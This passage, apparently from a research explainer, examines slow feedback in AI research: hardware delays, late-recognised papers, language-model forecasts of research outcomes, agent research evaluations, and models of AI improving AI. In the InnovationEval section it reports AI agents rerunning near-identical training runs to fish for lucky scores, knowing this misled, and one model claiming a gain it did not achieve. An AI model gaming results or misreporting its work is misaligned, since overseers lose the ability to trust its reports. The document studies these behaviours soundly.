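users in each group, where σ is the typical variation between users and δ is the difference to detect. If σ is as large as the average number of searches per user, detecting a rise of 0.23% takes about three million users in each group, while a rise of 10% takes only 1,600. Unless several tests can share the same users, a service can run only a few of them at a time, however many candidates its agents produce.

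## How are research directions judged when their payoff takes years to appear?

A research direction, such as a new kind of network or a new way of training one, may need many experiments and several papers before its value is clear. Researchers have to choose what to do next before then, so they rely on early experiments, peer review, citations and their own sense of what is promising. Both early experiments and citation counts have led researchers to undervalue ideas that later became important. Language models can now predict, somewhat better than chance, which of two ideas will do better in an experiment, but they have been tested only on results that arrive within days or months.

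### Four decades from backpropagation to deep networks

Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from the error in a network's output to calculate how each parameter should change. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) traces how long this method took to produce useful results.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1963 | First paper on backpropagation |
| 1976 and 1988 | Other researchers reinvent it |
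| 1982 | Deep convolutional networks, which look for local patterns in images |
| 1989 | Convolutional networks trained with backpropagation |
| 2000s | Researchers begin to train networks on GPUs |
| 2011 to 2015 | Deeper networks bring large gains on ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark |

Most of the algorithms were therefore ready more than twenty years before they worked well. Hooker blames the hardware for much of the delay. Computers of the time ran on CPUs, which suit long sequences of varied instructions and fetch their data through a single channel to memory. A neural network mainly needs matrix multiplications, which consist of many simple operations that can run at the same time. Networks turned out to need many layers to work well, but training such networks on a CPU quickly used up the memory channel's capacity.

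Several groups built specialized machines in the 1980s and 1990s. Most were designed for logic programming, which suited the rule-based AI of the period. A few were designed for neural networks, but custom chips cost too much without a consumer market to pay for them. GPUs had one because people bought them for video games. In 2012, Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

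Unsuitable software added to the delay. The main AI languages, LISP and Prolog, were awkward for neural networks, so most neural network researchers wrote low-level code until better tools appeared in the 1990s and 2000s.

A researcher who tested a deep network in 1990 could have measured its performance correctly and still drawn the wrong conclusion about its future. The test result was a proxy for the eventual payoff, and the relationship between the two changed when the hardware changed. More tests on the same machines would not have revealed that change.

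A long delay can also mean that the people who eventually make an idea work have to rediscover parts of it. Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose computer in 1837 but could not get parts made precisely enough to build it. Engineers built such machines about a century later, after vacuum tubes became available, and had to rediscover several of Babbage's ideas, including memory and conditional branching.

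### When the hardware may be at fault

The cause of a delay is easier to identify afterwards than while the delay lasts. Capsule networks, introduced in 2017, were meant to improve on convolutional networks, which handle rotated objects poorly and don't represent how an object's parts fit together. Hooker reports that capsule networks' unusual operations run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and Google's TPUs. Experiments on current chips therefore can't easily show whether capsule networks are a poor idea or a good one held back by hardware.

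A fair test of a research direction might require a new chip. Hooker estimates that developing one costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years, so a direction that depends on new hardware could wait that long for its first proper training run. Manufacturers also need a use for the chip that will last more than three years, which favours methods that have already succeeded. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage instead of writing one token after another. Chips built for transformers may make such alternatives look worse than they are.

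Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. The historical cases are also a biased sample because they describe ideas that eventually worked, while many other ideas were probably neglected for good reason.

### How common is late recognition?

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, looked for late recognition in 22 million papers from all fields. A "sleeping beauty" is a paper that attracts little attention for years and then suddenly becomes popular. They gave each paper a score,

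B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ),

where cₜ is the number of citations in year t after publication, and ℓₜ is the number it would have had if citations had changed in a straight line from the first year to the peak year. The sum runs from publication to the peak. A paper whose citations grow steadily scores zero. One with no citations for 50 years and 100 in the next year scores 2,450, while one that reaches the same peak after ten years without citations scores 450.

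Most papers had low scores, but there was no clear boundary between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties. Chance could not explain the high scores. When Ke and colleagues randomly reshuffled the citations among physics papers, the highest score was about 30, but one real paper scored 1,722.

One of the highest scores went to Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal component analysis, a technique now common in machine learning that summarizes many measurements with a few numbers. Its citations first rose sharply in 2002. But citations measure recognition of a paper rather than use of its idea. Statisticians had already used the technique for decades, so the 101-year delay greatly overstates how long the idea took to prove useful.

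Many sleeping beauties, papers that go largely unnoticed for years before being widely cited, became popular when researchers in another field found a use for them. Among the thousand papers that scored highest for delayed recognition, about 80% got at least three quarters of their citations from other fields. The people best placed to judge these papers when they appeared may therefore not have been the ones who later used them.

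Patience is not a good general rule, although a neglected paper can turn out to be important. Van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, summarizes earlier work in which a paper's chance of being rediscovered fell steeply the longer it had gone almost uncited.

### Why research taste is hard to learn

Research taste is skill at judging, before the results are in, which ideas are worth testing. People usually get better at this kind of judgment by making many judgments and finding out whether they were right, and slow research gives them few chances to do so.

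A researcher who spends five years on each direction sees eight outcomes in a forty-year career. Suppose this researcher picks the better of two directions 60% of the time. Distinguishing that skill from guessing takes about 150 outcomes, if we accept a 5% chance of mistaking a guesser for a skilled researcher and a 20% chance of missing the skill. Collecting 150 outcomes would take nearly 19 careers at five years each, compared with about twelve and a half hours at five minutes each.

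People may draw the wrong lessons even from eight outcomes, because each has many causes. Deep networks needed backpropagation, fast parallel chips, suitable software and enough layers, and a project that lacked any one of them could fail. Someone who backed neural networks in 1990 and gave up might reasonably have concluded that the idea was bad.

Researchers are more likely to find out that they pursued a bad direction than that they rejected a good one, because a rejected direction usually produces no result. A mistaken rejection goes unnoticed unless someone else pursues the idea.

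Peer review evaluates a paper within months, but its decisions are noisy. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments in which the machine learning conference NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round of reviewing. Reviewers also judge whether a paper deserves publication now, which is only loosely related to whether its direction will matter in ten years.

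Researchers also learn from other people's results, so the calculation of eight outcomes is too pessimistic. A language model can learn from thousands of published comparisons, far more than a researcher can.

### Can prediction replace waiting?

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether a language model could predict which of two competing research ideas would perform better. They collected pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules, and recorded which idea had won on most of the benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and combined it with a program that searched earlier literature for relevant papers. To make each prediction, this system was given descriptions of both ideas without the results.

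The system was right on 77% of 1,585 pairs that postdated the model's training data. GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning was right only about half the time, and other leading models of the period did little better. Training on the model's own written reasoning did not improve results, so the successful version gave a verdict without an explanation that researchers could check.

For the comparison with people, Wen and colleagues chose 45 harder pairs about language models and recruited 25 experts. Five experts judged each pair, spending about nine minutes each, and their majority vote counted as the human answer.

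| Predictor | Correct on the 45 pairs |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned system | 64.4% (29 pairs) |
| Best expert on each topic | 60.0% (27 pairs) |
| Majority of five experts | 48.9% (22 pairs) |

The experts did no better than chance, although they worked in these areas and most had published on their assigned topic. The system's lead over the majority is less certain because it is only seven pairs, or about one and a half standard errors if the two sets of mistakes are independent. The "best expert" figure overstates the humans' accuracy because Wen and colleagues picked the best experts after seeing their scores on the same pairs. Experts might also do better with more than nine minutes or with the kind of literature search the system used.

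The system also had to predict results for unpublished ideas, which it could not have seen in training. It was right on 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Each pair compared a new idea with an established method, so always picking the established method could also score above half if most new ideas failed.

Even modest accuracy can be useful when ideas take a long time to test. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each of the unpublished ideas. If a team has time to test only one idea from each pair, a predictor that is right 64% of the time improves on a coin toss, which is right 50% of the time. When the predictor is wrong, however, the team drops the better idea and won't find out that it was better.

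Forecasting which research ideas will succeed doesn't seem to require an especially large model. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small models trained for the task matched or beat the leading general-purpose ones. The study covered only language processing, and it didn't establish whether the predictions help researchers come up with better ideas.

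Asking a model whether an idea is innovative works less well. *MLRC-Bench*, a test of AI agents on research competitions, found that a language model's judgments of innovation did not match how well the methods performed. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*, published in October 2026, reports that small changes to the test setup can produce very different verdicts.

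This evidence doesn't show that prediction can replace a wait of several years. Wen and colleagues' system learned from thousands of benchmark results, and it predicted results that researchers already had when they published. Far fewer research directions have been followed for a decade, and their outcomes depended on the hardware and software of the time. For example, a model trained on papers from 1990 would have learned to predict poor results for deep networks.

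### Choosing the next experiment

Taste also matters within a project, when researchers choose which experiment to run next. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured this on eight unpublished research tasks. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran the experiments. Each attempt could use up to 40 GPU-hours or 120 hours of real time. Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard.

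The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a compute multiplier of 2.3, meaning it matched the experts with about 43% of their experimental compute. The uncertainty range, 1.15 to 4.37, is wide but entirely above 1. Each run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

The pace of improvement depends on the measure. Since December 2025, the best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores have kept doubling about every 14.6 months. One possible reason for the difference is that progress on a task slows towards the end, so a slightly better score corresponds to a large saving in compute.

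Anthropic studied similar choices in its researchers' everyday work. It searched coding sessions from January to March 2026 for moments when a researcher took a detour that held up the investigation, and found 129. Claude models, given only the work up to that moment, suggested a next step. Another Claude model, given the session's outcome, judged whether the suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

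These figures don't show that the model has better judgment than the researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the human decision had room for improvement. It says the test is not a like-for-like comparison. In a second set of 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If both rates held generally, decisions with room for improvement would have to make up at least 68% of all decisions for a model to win more than half.

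The second set shows that the judge wasn't simply favouring Claude. Another weakness is that nobody carried out the suggestions, so the judge had to guess what would have happened. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, because both come from the same moments. The consequences of most of these decisions would have appeared within the session, so the test covers short delays.

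### Agents on longer research problems

Agents improve steadily when short experiments give them a score, but in a research project they must also decide which experiments would answer the question. Two studies from 2026 tested this over a longer period.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, in which Epoch AI asked AI agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours, a strong existing method to improve on, and no internet access.

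On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. The method also slowed training, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 15%. The improvement seems to have come from methods the model had already learned. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance, contrary to the model's claim.

Both models reran nearly identical training runs so that luck would raise their scores, and their reasoning shows they knew this was misleading. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A person therefore had to check every claimed gain, which adds to the delay before anyone can rely on the result.

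The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of two newer models. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of the method and got the highest score. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several negative experiments, although the method was known to work. In ordinary research, nobody could have known that abandoning it was a mistake.

The comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage because Epoch AI chose a human project that had succeeded. Other human teams may have used as much computing power without finding anything, and no human team attempted the task under the same conditions. Fable 5's result may also understate its ability, since Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research.

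Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, neither of which had a single score to improve. They then asked each paper's authors to grade the agents' work as if it were a conference submission. One question was how to measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its parameters. The other was how to detect, without correct answers to compare against, that a model for data tables has become less accurate. Each agent was based on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for GPUs.

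The agents reviewed the literature, repaired their computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help. The authors still rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents had tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked data and discarded them too soon.

In the personality project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other, the agent tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Both agents used less than half of their budget for model use.

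While the agents worked, AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the authors later identified, and the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance. But the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. A run on the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had most of the same problems.

Two questions are a small sample, and the graders had already answered them their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. The rejections were clear enough that a slightly more lenient grader would probably also have rejected the papers. It is less certain how far the result applies to newer models such as Opus 5.5, which did well on *TasteVal*. *TasteVal* also gave the models a fixed problem and scored their results, so they didn't have to decide what would count as an answer.

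Delay does not explain these failures. The agents got most of their experimental results within hours and had time left to run better tests. Kirgis and colleagues expect that more time would have produced a longer paper with the same faults. Because the results came quickly, neither study shows how an agent would perform if they took a year. An agent that drops a good hypothesis after one weak test would probably do worse when each test is slow, but no one has measured this.

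### How much depends on rare ideas?

Anthropic argues that AI could advance a long way without good research taste. It says that ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart and that most progress in between is incremental. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and models already do much of this work well. Anthropic also suggests that models may acquire taste, as they did other abilities they once lacked, such as explaining why a joke is funny.

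The available measurements support this argument in some settings but not others. METR credited deeper ideas with only a small part of the speedup in the NanoGPT speedrun, but the speedrun trains one small model towards a fixed target. Gundlach and colleagues studied a longer period and a much wider range of model sizes, and traced most of the efficiency gains to just two changes, the transformer and a better balance between parameters and data. The better balance came from careful measurement of many training runs, which is closer to Anthropic's description of incremental work than to sudden insight.

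Rare ideas can also be quick to verify. In the same study, the transformer already had a large lead over the older LSTM at the easiest loss target, well before its full advantage appeared. An automated search that tried many unusual architectures in short runs could detect a lead of that size, but it would reject an idea that loses every early test, as deep networks did for decades on CPUs.

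## Does the slowest step set the pace of AI improving AI?

AI now helps build its successors. It has sped up some parts of that work, such as writing code, far more than others, and a large training run still takes months. In theory, such waits limit how fast a feedback loop of AI improving AI can grow, but they don't stop its growth. Measurements from 2026 show faster progress, but they don't show whether the wait between an improvement and the model that benefits from it has become shorter.

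### Amdahl's law

In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can be divided among them. The rest takes as long as before, which limits the total gain. The same arithmetic limits how much a faster kernel can shorten a training run, and it applies to research too. If a project spends a share w of its time waiting for experiments, and everything else becomes s times as fast, the whole project becomes

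1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

times as fast. Suppose a project takes ten weeks and half of that is waiting. If AI made all the other work instantaneous, the project would still take five weeks, so it would be only twice as fast.

| Share of time spent waiting | Everything else 2x as fast | 10x as fast | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.6x | 3.1x | 4x |
| 50% | 1.3x | 1.8x | 2x |
| 75% | 1.1x | 1.3x | 1.3x |
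| 90% | 1.05x | 1.1x | 1.1x |

The waiting also takes up a growing share of the project. If everything else becomes ten times as fast, the ten-week project takes five and a half weeks, and 91% of that is waiting. In *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how its own researchers use AI, OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks.

The METR researcher Thomas Kwa applied this reasoning to programming. If engineers spend half their time on work other than coding, and each piece of code still requires the same amount of that work, faster coding can at most double the amount of code they produce. Yet Anthropic reported an eightfold increase. Engineers must therefore be doing less of the other work for each piece of code, or writing code that is worth less. One comment on Kwa's post describes the second possibility, saying that developers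 test more product ideas than before but find good ones about as often.

Research output can increase much less than code output. If coding and other work are hard to substitute for each other, coding would have to be at least 23 times as fast to explain an eightfold increase in code, but researchers' overall output would be only 2.75 times as high.

### What the law leaves out

Amdahl's law describes a single project whose steps stay the same. Researchers can work on something else while they wait, change the order of the steps, or choose a faster test.

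Suppose a project has five rounds, each with a week of work followed by a week of waiting for an experiment to run. One researcher can run two such projects by working on one while the other waits. Now suppose AI cuts the work in each round to a tenth of a week. Each project takes 5.5 weeks instead of ten, as Amdahl's law predicts. But the researcher can now run eleven projects at once and finish two a week, compared with one every five weeks before. Output rises tenfold, although each project is less than twice as fast. This takes ten times as many machines, because ten experiments are running at any moment instead of one. Running projects in parallel also helps only if they don't depend on one another's results.

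A laboratory can readily switch to other work when one project is restricted, as OpenAI did in August 2026. On 7 August, early evidence suggested that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, so OpenAI allowed work on the model only in more secure environments. In the following week, the GPUs allocated to RL on Astra-class models fell by 59%. The allocation to other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. OpenAI's figures don't show whether the replacement experiments were as useful.

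Teams can also start follow-up experiments before they know which one they will need. If each test has two possible results and each result calls for a different next test, a team can run three rounds at once with 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 tests. It then waits once instead of three times, but four of the seven tests are unnecessary. This works only when the team can list the possible results and plan for each in advance, which is harder when an experiment reveals an unexpected problem.

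AI can also shorten the delay itself when much of it is preparation. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. With AI doing much of the implementation, they try far more ideas. At OpenAI, attendance has fallen at the office hours that several teams set up for researchers with broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them.

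### A model with the delay built in

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks when improvements in AI research ability begin to amplify themselves. Burtsev's model includes the length of the development cycle, which is the time from an improvement until a successor AI that incorporates it is used for research.

In the model, x stands for AI research capability. It measures how much cheaper a fixed set of research tasks has become, on a logarithmic scale, so a 1% fall in cost raises x by about 0.01. Capability grows at the rate

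dx/dt = r · f(x) · e^Φ.

Here r is the baseline productivity of research, which depends on people, money and computing power. The factor f(x) falls as researchers use up the easier improvements. The last factor is the boost from AI. Φ depends on capability one development cycle ago because newer improvements have not yet reached the models that researchers use.

Whether improvements amplify depends on three quantities:

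- The recursive gain, a, is how strongly better AI would raise research productivity if nothing got in the way.
- The operational closure, χ, is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment. It lies between 0 and 1.
- The hardening rate, σ, is how quickly further progress becomes more difficult as capability rises.

Together they give

R = χa/σ.

For example, let a = 6, χ = 0.5 and σ = 2, so R = 1.5. An improvement that raises x by 0.01 makes research 3% more productive through better AI (0.5 × 6 × 0.01), but about 2% less productive because further progress is harder. The net effect is positive, so a small lead grows over time. If R were below 1, the lead would shrink.

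The delay, τ, does not appear in R. To see why, consider a small lead in capability, ξ, over the path that progress would otherwise have followed. If capability is rising at speed v, the lead changes at the rate

−vσ · ξ(t) + vχa · ξ(t − τ).

At the threshold, the lead is constant, so it is the same now as it was one cycle ago. The two terms then cancel when χa = σ, for any delay.

The delay does limit how fast the lead can grow. However fast research becomes, the growth rate stays below

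ln R / τ.

A lead can grow by at most a factor of R per cycle. With R = 1.5, doubling takes at least 1.7 cycles, or about 10 months with six-month cycles and about 5 months with three-month cycles. This is the doubling time for the lead produced by a small improvement, not for the total capability of AI.

The limit matters only when research is already fast. The table gives the doubling time for R = 1.5 at several values of vσ, the rate at which progress uses up the easier improvements. The top row uses the baseline pace in Burtsev's scenarios.

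| vσ, per year | Doubling time, six-month cycle | Doubling time, three-month cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | About 18 years | About 17 years |
| 1 | 28 months | 23 months |
| 10 | 12 months | 7 months |
| Unlimited | 10 months | 5 months |

Halving the cycle makes almost no difference at the slow pace, because the lead barely changes within a cycle, but it halves the doubling time at the highest pace. Whether the slowest step sets the pace therefore depends on how fast everything else has become, much as in Amdahl's law.

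Self-amplification can also end. In Burtsev's main version, progress gets harder without limit as capability approaches the maximum that current methods can achieve, so R eventually falls below 1. A new architecture or training method could raise that maximum and start another period of amplification.

Burtsev's scenarios show how much the result depends on the recursive gain. They all use a six-month development cycle and two milestones, AGI (AI with broad human-level ability) and ASI (AI that is far more capable).

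| Recursive gain a | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

In the last scenario, the step from AGI to ASI takes less than one development cycle. The speed comes from earlier improvements, because those made after AGI have not yet fed back into research when ASI arrives. The two milestones can therefore be less than six months apart even with a six-month delay.

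These numbers are not forecasts. Burtsev chose the baseline pace to match expert surveys and assumed the six-month cycle, and no data yet constrain the values for gain, closure or hardening. Nobody has tested the model against the history of AI development. The main scenarios also keep the delay fixed, so they don't show how much a shorter cycle would change the dates.

Improvements can also spread between laboratories. Suppose two laboratories each have R = 0.8, so neither can sustain amplification alone, but each one's improvements also help the other with a strength of 0.4. Their combined R is 1.2, so improvements amplify. Transfers take time too, and Burtsev assumes a one-year delay in a scenario where rival blocs copy each other's advances slowly.

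### Does retraining stop the loop?

Some researchers expect experiments to hold back even AI systems that do research very quickly. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, argues that digital researchers running at superhuman speed would still have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results. It predicts that the problem would be worst for experiments in the physical world and smaller for simulations. Five AI researchers interviewed by Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, also saw the running time of experiments as a limit.

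Genewein and colleagues don't conclude that the loop must stall, because more capable systems might have better hypotheses and so need fewer experiments. How much this would help is an open question, as is whether methods of evaluating AI can keep up with systems that exceed human ability.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines one of the slowest steps, retraining models from scratch. A software intelligence explosion is a period in which AI rapidly improves AI software without needing more chips. The note concludes that retraining would slow such an explosion but not stop it, because better software can also make training faster.

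Software "doubles" when the same chips can achieve twice as much with it. Forethought estimates that once AI does all the research, software must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. For the whole cycle to take half as long, training must also take half as long, which a laboratory can achieve by using one more doubling to train an equally capable model with half the computation. The pace of the whole cycle therefore doubles after six software doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

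More generally, if the pace would double after N software doublings, retraining raises that number to N + 1. This is a 10% increase if N is ten and a 100% increase if N is one, so retraining slows the most explosive scenarios the most.

In a second calculation, retraining matters much more. In this scenario, AI suddenly takes over all research while training runs are still long and software is improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. The table shows how many months capability then takes to become infinite in the model, though in reality some other limit would come first.

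| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run lasts 30 days | First run lasts 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

The two calculations differ because the 20% figure assumes that laboratories gradually shorten their training runs as progress speeds up. If automation arrives suddenly, they will have had no reason to shorten them beforehand. A laboratory that expects a sudden change could prepare by training smaller models in shorter runs, though those models would be less capable.

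Forethought calls the work a rough research note, and some of its simplifications make retraining appear to slow progress more than it would. In the 20% calculation, software research stops while a model trains, but in practice the two overlap. Both calculations leave out improvements that don't require training a new model from scratch, such as better tools or more efficient ways of running a model.

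However, assuming that training time falls in proportion to computation may overstate the speedup. Halving the computation halves the training time only if the laboratory can still divide the work efficiently among its chips, and other parts of the cycle may not shrink at all. Suppose a six-month cycle consists of three months of training and three months of testing and deployment. Even instantaneous training would leave a cycle of three months. In Burtsev's model with R = 1.5, the shortest possible doubling time would fall from 10 months to 5, and it could fall further only if testing or deployment also became faster.

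### Scarce compute and slow answers

A shortage of compute and a long wait for results can both slow research, but adding chips helps much more with the shortage. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 GPUs and each experiment uses 100 of them for a week. It can complete ten experiments a week. With another 1,000 GPUs, it could complete twenty, but each would still take a week.

The laboratory could instead use 200 GPUs per experiment. If each experiment became 1.86 times as fast, as Llama 3's training did when Meta doubled its GPUs, it would finish in a little under four days. But the gain shrinks as more GPUs are added to a run, and extra GPUs barely shorten a test of how an agent performs over a week of work.

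When compute is scarce, promising experiments wait in a queue, but when results are slow to arrive, machines may be free while researchers wait for a particular result to decide what to run next. Research taste helps with both problems, because a team that chooses better experiments needs fewer of them.

Burtsev treats a shortage of chips as a limit on deployment. In one example, ASI needs 100 times as much compute as AGI, and the available compute grows at a rate of 0.25 per year. If laboratories reach AGI with eight times the compute it needs, they need another 12.5-fold increase to reach ASI, which takes about ten years. In that scenario, the software takes almost twelve years to get from AGI to ASI, so the hardware is ready in time. If they have only twice the compute AGI needs, the hardware takes almost sixteen years and delays ASI, and shortening development cycles would not speed up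 the construction of data centres.

### What the measurements show

The most direct evidence on the pace of AI improving AI comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

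The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The table gives the estimates reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2x, though 1.3x or 3x would not surprise it |
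| AECI, main analysis | 1.9x (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| AECI, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers | 1.4x |

The last row could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. It could also mean that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other developers do.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. AI does not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own.

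There is little public evidence about bottlenecks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the assessment to mean that no clear bottlenecks stand in the way of further acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

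Davidson argues that the doubling is evidence against the most extreme view of compute bottlenecks, which holds that extra research labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. The doubling doesn't test a more moderate view, in which compute limits the speed-up to several times today's pace. The same reasoning applies to delay. A twofold speed-up shows that long training runs have not prevented acceleration so far, but they could still prevent a tenfold one.

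Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much faster the researchers themselves must have become. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, since training compute grows too. For total progress to double without faster growth in compute, algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size and causes of the speed-up are uncertain. The calculation then assumes that algorithmic progress depends equally on labour and on compute for experiments:

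algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute).

With the same compute, making algorithmic progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Because ideas also get harder to find, Cotra suggests the labour needed may now be about ten times as much. Anthropic staff estimate that they work about twelve times as fast on average, but this comes from informal emoji polls, and METR treats it as very loose evidence.

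Amdahl's law offers another explanation that fits the same figures about equally well but leads to a very different forecast. If staff do their own work twelve times as fast and the pace of progress has only doubled, about 45% of the original time went to steps that AI has not sped up. Making staff 100 times as fast would then raise the pace only from 2 to about 2.2 times the original rate. Under Cotra's formula, the same change would nearly triple the current pace of algorithmic progress, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

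It also takes time to find out that progress has accelerated. Brinsa reports that in August, Anthropic publicly described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2", while METR calculated from the private version of the same report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR judged that Anthropic's mid-July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Burtsev's model predicts a similar difficulty, because a loop that has just begun to amplify itself looks much like ordinary progress.

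### How long is a development cycle?

A laboratory could double its pace of improvement by producing new models twice as often or by making each improvement twice as large. For example, if its models used to gain ten points every six months, they could now gain ten every three months or twenty every six. The index would rise equally fast on average in both cases, but in Burtsev's model the shorter cycle would allow future gains to compound up to twice as fast. METR's public estimates don't separate the two cases or include figures for how much individual stages of training have sped up.

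OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 was the highest since it began counting in January 2025. Use of its coding agent, Codex, also increased, but so did OpenAI's available compute, which grew significantly, so the figures don't show how much of the rise came from the agents. By mid-August, agents were running for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. But people still stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

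More experiments per person don't have to mean shorter ones. Over a long period,

experiments finished per week = experiments running at once / weeks each one takes.

A researcher could finish four experiments a week by running four at a time for a week each, or two at a time for half a week each. The weekly count would be the same, but with the shorter experiments the researcher would learn from each result sooner. OpenAI's count covers experiments of every length, so it could rise even if the largest training runs took longer.

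Release dates don't show how long an improvement takes to reach the models that researchers use. OpenAI releases a model every two or three months, but a laboratory can start work on the next model before finishing the current one. If each model took nine months and a new one started every three months, releases would also be three months apart, but an improvement discovered today might take nine months to reach researchers. With R = 1.5, Burtsev's limit would then give a doubling time of at least 15 months, three times as long as for a three-month delay.

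For models that Anthropic never released, METR used the day most employees got access, according to Brinsa. That date is more useful than the public release date because it marks when a model can start helping to build its successor. Measuring a full cycle would also require knowing when researchers made the improvements that went into the model, but neither METR nor OpenAI has published those dates.
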